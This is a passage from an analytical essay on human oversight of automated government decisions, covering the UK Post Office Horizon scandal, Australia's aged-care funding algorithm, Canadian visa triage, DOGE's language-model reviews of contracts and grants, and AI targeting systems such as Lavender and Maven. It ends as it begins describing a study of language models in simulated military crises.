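| EU, GDPR | Article 22's protection, if the official drew strongly on the score |
| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | A trained overseer with authority to disregard the score, and an explanation of its role |
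| United Kingdom | None of the Article 22C safeguards, if his involvement was meaningful |
| Canada, federal | Notice and an explanation that depend on the system's level |
| Alberta | Notice that the agency uses such a system |
| Quebec | Nothing specific to automation, because a person decided |
| United States, federal | Human oversight and an appeal, if the score was a principal basis |

The Canadian law firm Blakes (2026) sees a trend towards Alberta's approach. Its evidence includes Bill C-36, a proposed federal privacy law that would cover predictions and recommendations with significant effects.

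Australia has been slower to legislate, despite its own experience with automated decisions. In July 2026 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead work on a law, but no draft had appeared by November. From 10 December 2026, a separate amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when programs make, or contribute substantially to, significant decisions. The aged-care algorithm that the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised shows why people affected by such decisions might want more than disclosure in a privacy policy.

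### Whether reviewers can do the job

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks most of these laws rest on a false assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that restricted solely automated decisions, protected officials' discretion or required human involvement to be meaningful. He found that people generally cannot do what the policies require, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding mistakes of their own. He also found that the promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In Loomis's case, for example, the Wisconsin court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but still allowed judges to use it, trusting them to exercise their discretion. When such a system fails, the reviewer takes the blame while the agency and the supplier keep it, which is consistent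 with Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

Working conditions make the problem worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on overseers who are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

He would require an agency to justify a system before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, given how much discretion the decision needs and how far the program can be trusted. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the task. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. The Robodebt proposal could hardly have passed this review, since officials would have had to defend averaging in public instead of leaving it out of a cabinet paper. The process would cause delay, which matters to people in a backlog, and public approval doesn't guarantee justice for an unpopular group.

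Green's criticism of reviewers is well supported for people who get a score and a few minutes, but it is less convincing as a general claim because reviewers differ. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of bail judges improved on the score when they overrode it, so an agency could measure which reviewers do this well and give them the difficult cases. Unlike the bail judges, a reviewer with the payroll letter also has a relevant fact that the program never received.

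Officials have real power to override a score only if they have time to do so and won't be punished for it. Recording reasons also helps, but an agency must require reasons both when officials follow the score and when they depart from it. Otherwise, the extra paperwork gives them another reason to agree with the score. Requiring officials to name the evidence they relied on in every refusal would cost more, but it would give the person refused something to dispute on appeal.

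Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, is examining whether such review exists in practice. The country's public employment service uses a statistical tool to help caseworkers decide which jobseekers may join *Rusta och matcha* ("Equip and match"), a support programme. Omni's *Arbetsförmedlingens AI-system ska granskas* cites earlier press reports describing the tool as a black box that nobody really understood. According to Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, IMY planned to inspect the service in late November 2026 and have staff demonstrate the tool in live use. It would interview caseworkers separately over the following weeks to find out whether the algorithm was in effect deciding without any real human assessment. IMY is also examining whether the service collected more data than the law allows.

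Interviewing caseworkers is useful because managers may describe a freedom to overrule the computer that caseworkers don't have in practice. But interviews and override counts alone cannot show whether human review reduces errors. For example, a computer might make 10,000 recommendations, 400 of them wrong. Caseworkers might change 100, correcting 40 mistakes but replacing 60 correct recommendations with wrong ones. The service could truthfully report that people reviewed every case and overruled the computer 100 times, even though they caught one mistake in ten and raised the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 420. Only an independent check of a sample of cases would reveal this.

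### Decisions that no system should make

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that some decisions need a person however good the program becomes. This counts against a conclusion that might be drawn from Green's criticism, that the law should stop requiring people where a program is more accurate than those who check it. The paper's "non-delegable core" includes decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Weizenbaum made a similar argument in the 1970s, but his reason was that computers lacked compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open what computers can do. They argue that a program cannot bear responsibility, so when a chain of authority ends in one, citizens have nobody to remove or sanction.

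They answer three objections. The first is that people wrote the rules, so people made the decision. They reply that the people who wrote the rules could not foresee these cases and so never considered them. The second is that another AI could check the first, which they say only makes the chain longer. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this but reply that it improves what the system does without changing who answers for it. They also warn that better systems increase the danger, because nobody feels able to contradict a machine that is nearly always right.

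The argument establishes that somebody must answer for each serious decision, but it is less clear that this person must take part in making it. A minister can answer to parliament for a formula, and an appeals officer with the full file can answer for an individual result. Drawing on research into why people accept authority, Abiri stresses giving them reasons they can understand and a credible second look at their case. Neither requires a human to make the first decision. Insisting that a human make it could also harm people. If Kleinberg and colleagues were right about bail in New York, judges jailed many people who would have been released had the decisions followed a model's predictions. Those people may not be satisfied that a human was responsible for their detention.

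The case for a human decision is strongest where an appeal would come too late to prevent the harm, as with deportation to a country where the person might be killed. It is much weaker for a housing allowance, because the agency can pay the arrears two weeks later.

### The Post Office and the computer that nobody could question

In Britain's Post Office scandal, people made every decision, and Engin and colleagues would reserve nearly all of those decisions for people. Around 2000, subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran local branches, began using Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often brought a private prosecution for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence,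 most of them prosecuted by the Post Office.

English law made it hard for subpostmasters to challenge the computer. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party that relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal it. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. That presumption works well enough for a speedometer or a clock. A defendant can rebut it, but to do so subpostmasters needed error records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for such material but did not get enough of it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she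 was pregnant.

The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability, a problem the missile warnings also posed. Suppose that 10,000 branches each produce twelve monthly accounts a year, and that the software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 2,000. It is right 99.95 percent of the time, yet it produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If 40 subpostmasters a year steal, 60 of every 100 large shortfalls are caused by the software. A jury that hears only that the system is reliable will convict the wrong person more often than the right one.

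In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Bugs could create apparent shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

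The statute cleared the subpostmasters but left in place the presumption that a computer behind criminal evidence had worked. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and the consultation closed that April. Bringing back section 69 for every text message and breathalyser reading would slow thousands of ordinary trials, so the ministry looked for a narrower rule for software-generated evidence. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had already suggested one, under which a party relying on a system would first disclose the system's known bugs, error logs and audits. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed that June, gave people new rights to question a computer's decision about a benefit but did not change the presumption in criminal courts.

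## Care funding, visas and AI in civil agencies, 2024 to 2026

On 1 November 2025 the Australian government launched Support at Home, which pays for services such as cleaning, cooking and physiotherapy so that old people can stay out of nursing homes. A program called the Integrated Assessment Tool sets each person's funding. The assessor who interviewed the person has no power to change the result, even if certain that it is wrong.

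### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor visits or telephones the applicant and works through a questionnaire, which can take three hours if the person's needs are complex. The questionnaire draws on 11 established clinical tests of mobility, memory, depression and the like. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an account of a Senate hearing in 2026, reports that about 24 percent of assessments took place by telephone.

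The answers then go through two algorithms. One assigns a priority category, which determines how long the applicant waits for funding. The other determines whether she is eligible and, if so, which of eight funding levels she receives. The levels range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. An error of one level can cost her 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

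The funding algorithm has three layers, as set out in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a collection of emails and briefing notes released under freedom of information law:

1. It identifies what the person can still do for herself.
2. It considers how well the help she already has meets her needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complicated than those of other people with the same abilities and the same help.

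The third layer uses regression equations, which multiply each answer by a weight and add the results. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not these equations, so a lawyer with the rules and a client's answers could follow only part of the calculation.

David Pocock, an independent senator, described a man in his electorate who had very poor sight but could reach the toilet because he knew his own house. The man couldn't see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. The algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and put him at level two, although Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have given him level four. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that the man's daughter moved in and was using up her long service leave while he waited for a new assessment. Mrs Dale's payroll letter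 failed because the housing program had no input for it. This tool does have free-text boxes where an assessor could have explained the man's situation, but the government left them out of the funding calculation. They only help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known.

### How assessors lost the override

In a 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people, assessors could override the tool. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 real assessments and hired the consultants Taylor Fry to check whether the data were good enough to build on. The consultants advised that a system of this kind should run for a period without determining anyone's funding. They stressed that their opinion depended on the option of keeping a human decision-maker, and that they had not examined whether the system could work without one.

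The government decided to remove the override in the 2024–25 budget. When senators asked who had made the decision, an official said it was "made by government". Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance still promised assessors an override. On the eve of the launch, the department issued a revised manual and phoned the organisations that employ the assessors. The tool kept its override function, but assessors could now use it only to recommend a nursing home or a short-term programme such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home care, they had to accept the algorithm's level. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the organisations through contract management.

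Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible, defended the change at the hearing. He said that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved the highest of the four old funding levels for 20 to 25 percent of people nationally but for as many as 60 percent in some places. Unspent funds had reached 4 billion dollars, which he took as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

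This argument is serious because aged-care money is limited, and an assessor who raises one person's level of help makes others wait longer. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story, reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. But the algorithm can only be as consistent as the answers it receives, and two assessors may disagree about how well a daughter's visits meet her father's needs. The government could also have limited overrides and required reasons for them. It had little evidence for choosing between these options because officials could not say how often assessors had disagreed with the algorithm.

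The law still requires a person, called an assessment delegate, to make the decision. Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change anything. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that they checked that assessors had filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said. This is almost exactly the position of Mrs Dale's housing official after he lost his override. It also leaves the assessor open to blame when a result looks wrong. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of forbidding assessors to correct mistakes and then holding them responsible for them.

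### Families ask for reviews

People can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. Liao reports 989 requests between November and early June, compared with 170 in all of the previous financial year under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59 percent of those 224. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The published figures do not account for the other 65.

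That figure does not mean the algorithm is wrong 59 percent of the time. As in Michigan, the people who contest a decision are not typical, and the total is small compared with the 200,000 or more assessments made each year. A reviewer may also have changed a result because the assessor had entered something incorrectly. If the reviewer must follow the same rules, he can correct the entries but has to accept the result the algorithm calculates from them, so a formula with badly chosen weights could pass every review.

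Some of the worst complaints concerned waiting times. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that a woman with a progressive neurological disease was told to expect a wait of ten to eleven months. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait. In June the government announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise how quickly they were deteriorating. Such illnesses are examples of Meehl's broken-leg problem, in which a formula misses a rare but decisive fact. The new route helps people with motor neurone disease, but those with other fast-moving illnesses have to wait until officials notice those diseases too.

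Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt. Both systems left people arguing with a computer's result, but their legal positions differ. Robodebt did not follow the law on income, whereas the aged-care rules required assessors to accept the tool's result.

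In June the department also made it easier to correct an assessment after the algorithm had run. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thought the change avoided the deeper questions about the tool. The change may also tempt a conscientious assessor to adjust her answers until the level looks right. Colorado's caseworkers entered false incomes for much the same reason. Data altered in this way would be useless for improving the formula.

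### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably and "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. The released emails are consistent with this. In the second half of October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still discussing what authority reviewers had.

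The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people received a wrong one, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The finding of unreasonable administration therefore rests on how the department built, explained and supervised the system. To test clinical accuracy, independent clinicians would need to assess a sample of people without seeing the levels the algorithm assigned, and their assessments would then need to be compared with those levels. Pocock had pointed out in the Senate that nobody had done this.

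The department relied instead on its 22,000 trial assessments and on more than 200,000 later ones that had informed changes to the algorithm. Blair Comley, its most senior official, told senators there was a "very significant line of sight" between the versions it had tested and the final one. Anderson objected that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Comley's point may be fair for the questions, many of which were probably the same, but it is much weaker for the ban on overrides, since assessors in the early trial could overrule the tool.

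Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because a statistician could understand the equations but the department had not released them. The planners who used the hamlet grades in Vietnam were in the same position. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, and Anderson thought it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce results. He found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them.

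The department also supervised its contractors too little. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a Guardian report, says that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* values those contracts at 1.5 billion dollars over five years. This undermines the department's best argument, because a government that fixes the formula for consistency has even more reason to check the assessors who supply its inputs.

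Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" it and pointed to a procedure for escalating complex cases. Mark Butler and Sam Rae, the ministers responsible, acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right". The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, and that review should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

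The new route would let somebody depart from the formula while the department kept control of spending, which answers the government's main worry about overrides. How well it works will depend largely on what counts as exceptional and how long a review takes, since a frail person can deteriorate considerably in three months. According to Head Topics, a Senate committee went further in its interim report in November, calling for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the time of the assessment. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, had already introduced a bill to restore the override.

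### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses a computer program to help approve visitor visas, but the program cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. The department began using it to sort some applications in 2018, and since 2022 has used it for all those made from outside the country. The sorting rules come partly from machine learning on past decisions and partly from experienced officers. If an application looks routine, the program approves its eligibility, which mainly means accepting that the applicant is a real visitor who will go home. An officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. For all other applications, an officer also decides eligibility.

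This design is better than Australia's for people with unusual cases, because their applications go to an official with discretion. The department has reported that the program makes the eligibility check on routine applications 87 percent faster. But the sorting can hurt applicants it does not approve. If officers would refuse 200 of every 1,000 applications, and the program first approves 400 of the safest, the officers then refuse 200 of the remaining 600, or one in three instead of one in five. An officer used to refusing that often may begin to read new files with suspicion. If officers used to be too hard on applicants from a particular country, rules learned from their decisions may also send those applicants to the slower queue.

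Another tool, Chinook, probably affects refusals more directly, although it is only a spreadsheet. It displays many applications in rows and helps officers write refusal notes from standard wording. In 2021, lawyers learned how it worked from evidence in a court case, which also revealed that the department did not keep officers' working notes from the spreadsheet. When an Iranian applicant challenged a refusal partly because of Chinook, the Federal Court ruled in 2023 that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. The ruling is correct about who signed, but it does not settle how much attention the officer gave to each application.

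Applicants refused a visitor visa have no ordinary appeal, so they must apply again or ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Refusal letters traditionally contained stock phrases, such as a doubt that the applicant would leave Canada, so applicants or their lawyers requested the officer's notes under access to information or privacy law. These requests became so common that the immigration department receives more of them than the rest of the federal government. Since July 2025 the department has attached the notes to some refusal letters. This spares applicants a wait of weeks or months, but the notes include only the officer's reasoning, not the rules that sorted the file.

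In November 2025 Canada published a register of more than 400 AI systems in federal use, listing basic facts such as each system's purpose and developer. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), by Dipto Das and colleagues, examined 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems served internal efficiency, and that the register obscured the discretion and training of the people who operated them. A refused applicant can learn from the register that a triage system exists, but not what it did with her application. A spreadsheet like Chinook also has no obvious place in a register of AI. The same difficulty could arise in Australia. When asked about its tool, the health department said it was not aware of any AI in aged-care assessments (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*).

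### Contracts, grants and rules in Washington

Australia's formula took years to develop, and an expert could at least check its weights. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, needs only an instruction in ordinary English. One person can use it to turn a vague policy into thousands of judgements in an afternoon, without writing a specification that anyone could review.

In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, sent a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. He had no background in health care or government. He wrote a program that used a language model to judge from roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract whether it was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. His instructions told the model to keep contracts that directly supported patient care, but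 it had little information about how a hospital worked. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts munchable. It also produced false values, listing about 1,100 contracts at 34 million dollars each when some were worth only thousands. ProPublica obtained the code and published an investigation in June 2025.

Department staff reviewed the model's list and officials made the cancellations, so in form this was decision support. But some staff had only hours to defend a contract, in a statement no longer than a text message. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia admitted that there had been mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. The department replied that its reviews were thorough. Lavingia could therefore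 point to the reviewers' judgement, while the reviewers could point to a list that had the authority of the White House.

It emerged in court that two of the cost-cutters reviewing grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and museums, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants. They asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and requested an answer of under 120 characters. ChatGPT flagged a grant to replace a museum's heating and air conditioning, among others. The agency ended more than 1,400 grants in April 2025, in letters that carried its acting chairman's name. Writers and scholars sued, and in July 2025 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, temporarily blocked some of the terminations because they probably discriminated against particular viewpoints. The same objection would have applied if clerks had read the grants,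 but ChatGPT made it practical to ask the question about every grant and left a record that lawyers could later obtain.

The team also applied AI to federal regulations. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* described a plan to use a program to find about 100,000 rules, half the total, that the law no longer required. The housing department had already used the program on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law in several places. The White House said that no single plan had been approved. Unlike cancelling a supplier's contract, repealing a regulation normally requires public notice and a chance to comment, which gives opponents time to find such errors before the repeal takes effect.

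### Medicare's paid reviewers

In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65, began a six-year trial of AI review in six states. It covers certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI, which may include language models, to compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation to refuse payment.

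The government has good reason to look closely at these treatments. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about 250 million dollars in 2019 to more than 10 billion in 2024, far more than any change in patients' wounds could explain. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save by stopping unnecessary treatment, which gives them an incentive to refuse requests. If the share were 15 percent, a company would earn 3,000 dollars for refusing a 20,000-dollar implant and nothing for approving it. Medicare can also adjust the companies' pay for accuracy and speed, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

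A clinician's signature on a refusal means little if the clinician barely reviewed the request. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal in a system that sent them claims in batches. Cigna disputed this account, and nobody has shown that the Medicare companies work the same way. Doctors whose requests fail can resubmit them as often as they like, or provide the treatment and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay. In the private plans that many older Americans use instead of traditional Medicare, the health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12 percent of refusals in 2023, but the plans fully or partly reversed 82 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

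A House committee voted in September 2025 to deny funding for the trial, and other members of Congress introduced a bill to end it, but the trial still started on schedule.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a program called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. The state's information technology agency had built Diella with Microsoft. It had begun that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions about tenders and make them "100 percent" free of corruption.

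Rama's public reason for the idea was that Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in government contracts is one of the main obstacles. A program has no relatives to favor, but a corrupt official can still rig a tender before anybody scores the bids, for example by requiring experience that only one firm has. Even if the program then scored every bid correctly, it would award the contract to that firm and make the result look clean. At the launch, the government did not explain how Diella would prevent this or how people would check its work.

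The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, since ministers must be adult citizens, and its members threw objects in parliament when the government played a video of Diella's speech. The president's decree had already made Rama formally responsible for creating the virtual minister and for how it worked. It did not name Diella as an ordinary minister.

In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors placed the director of the information technology agency and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicion concerned the agency's contracts, not any decision by Diella, and an arrest does not prove guilt. Still, anyone at the agency who could have tampered with a tender by hand might also have been able to tamper with the program meant to replace officials in that process.

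## AI in military targeting and nuclear command, 2023 to 2026

Armies have begun using AI to find and rank targets, even though an air strike, unlike a rigged tender, cannot be cancelled and redone. An officer usually approves each strike, so the AI is officially only decision support. Whether the officer really decides depends largely on what he can find out about a target in the time he has.

### Lavender and the Gospel

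Israel's army used two AI targeting systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel recommended buildings to bomb. Lavender recommended people to target, according to an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine.

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham how Lavender worked. It learned the habits of known militants from surveillance data, then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Changing phones often could raise the score, as could sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant. As with Burgess's parole table, somebody had to choose the score at which a man became a target. At its longest, the list of targets had about 37,000 names.

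Officers who checked a sample of several hundred names reportedly found that about 10 percent were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would remove a woman the program had flagged, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had bought the militant's old phone. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours.

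The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, called such systems "merely tools for analysts", and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require independent examinations while giving officers 20 seconds for each. But the officers were anonymous, and the public has no independent test of Lavender to check their figures against.

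These systems also removed a practical limit on bombing. An air force that runs out of targets has to stop or look harder, but with a constantly growing list it can continue for as long as it has bombs. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff who said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously.

### Maven and the 5,000 targets

The American equivalent began in 2017 as Project Maven, which helped analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Google, the first AI contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018, and that the software company Palantir later replaced it. The Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports. Computer vision marks possible targets, and a language model lets officers question the system in ordinary English.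 During the Iran war, that model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The software ranks the targets, compares the aircraft and weapons available for each, and presents options to a commander, who decides whether to strike. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it.

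Some accounts report a more dramatic rise, from under 100 targets a day to 5,000. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, took the figure from a *WIRED* article based on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had told Manson that computer vision raised the number to 1,000 and that language models then multiplied it by five. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, attributes the claim to a single official and presents it as what the technology allows. The figure is therefore an estimate of capacity, and it did not come from the Iran war. Manson told Tech Policy Press that she wrote the book with a future war between the United States and China in mind.

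The actual pace in Iran was much slower. Breaking Defense quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. The software did not find all of them. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says that on the first day American forces worked from a target list that Central Command, the headquarters for the region, had kept for years. The supply of targets evidently does not set the pace on its own. The pace in Iran later eased, probably because commanders were saving missiles that cost about 3.5 million dollars each. In Yemen in 2025, when the military already had Maven, American forces hit fewer than 20 targets a day, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

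How much time would these rates leave for review? Tech Brew reports that target identification took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and now takes about 20 people. Suppose that all 20 work twelve hours a day and do nothing except check targets, and that one person checks each:

| Rate | Targets a day | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 42 minutes |
| First day | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
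| Claimed capacity | 5,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |

If the 20 can spend only a quarter of their shift on checking, the last figure falls to 43 seconds. Pakistan Observer's *AI-enabled war on Iran*, an opinion piece, gets almost the same figure by assuming that each officer handled 80 targets an hour in Iran, a rate for which it cites only Wikipedia. The rate seems to go back to a 2024 Bloomberg report in which an Army targeting officer told Manson he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. So it describes one officer's top speed two years before the war. Three minutes may be enough to check a tank in open desert, but for a building in a town, an officer has to ask who is inside, how old the information is, and how many civilians the strike may kill.

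### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military inquiry found that the strike probably relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and its colourful murals were visible in public satellite images.

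Investigators had not established whether Maven played any part in the strike when NPR discussed it that spring, in an introduction reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. If the school was on the old list, a person had made the original mistake years earlier. Maven could then have ranked the wrong entry as efficiently as a correct one, and an officer who saw only the ranking would have had no reason to doubt it. Software that compared every entry with recent images might have caught the mistake, which is a serious argument for using more AI in targeting, but somebody has to ask for such a check and act on the result. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the Trump administration had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian casualties.

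There is little evidence that AI has made strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia, where civilian harm increased, and found no sign that the system had reduced it. Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017.

Speed did not win the war either. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November, nearly nine months after the first strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who thinks leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory. The hamlet grades had encouraged a similar confusion in Vietnam.

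### Whom to blame for an autonomous weapon

Maven and Lavender leave the last step to a person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considered weapons that do not, in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own, perhaps to frighten others or to avoid the trouble of guarding prisoners. A just war, he argued, requires that somebody can fairly answer for such a crime, and he examined three candidates:

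- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If it learns and chooses for itself, they also cannot control its choices, any more than parents control those of their grown children.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. An army can decide to hold him responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.
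- The machine made the choice, but punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control but are not fit to take the blame themselves.

The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use the weapon. If tests show that it misidentifies one target in ten and he uses it against 200, he can expect about 20 wrong strikes, though he cannot know which ones they will be. By Thompson's test, that ignorance does not excuse him, just as not choosing where each shell lands does not excuse a commander who fires inaccurate artillery into a town.

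This reply works for any error that testing has revealed or should have revealed, which probably includes most of the errors real systems make. It works less well for Sparrow's example. If years of honest testing had produced nothing like an attack on surrendering soldiers, the commander took a reasonable risk, and punishing him as a murderer would be unjust. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, but do not think this makes the weapon wrong to use. Society already permits bridges and medicines with a small known risk of killing people, and blames engineers or regulators only when the risk exceeds what it agreed to tolerate. But civilians under an air strike have not agreed to the risk, unlike the people who accept the risk of a bridge and usually get to use it.

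The law also makes it hard to punish commanders for unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons. Courts can convict commanders who fail to prevent crimes by their soldiers, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander intended an unlawful attack or, in some courts, was reckless. A commander can therefore deserve blame and still escape any penalty, an accountability gap that a new law could close. At Minab, where no autonomous weapon was involved, the harder problem is that so many people handled a wrong coordinate without checking it.

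### Language models in war games

American security agencies have also begun using language models for planning, and researchers have tested what the models recommend in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, simulated 14 days of interaction among eight imaginary countries, with one model playing them all. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games.

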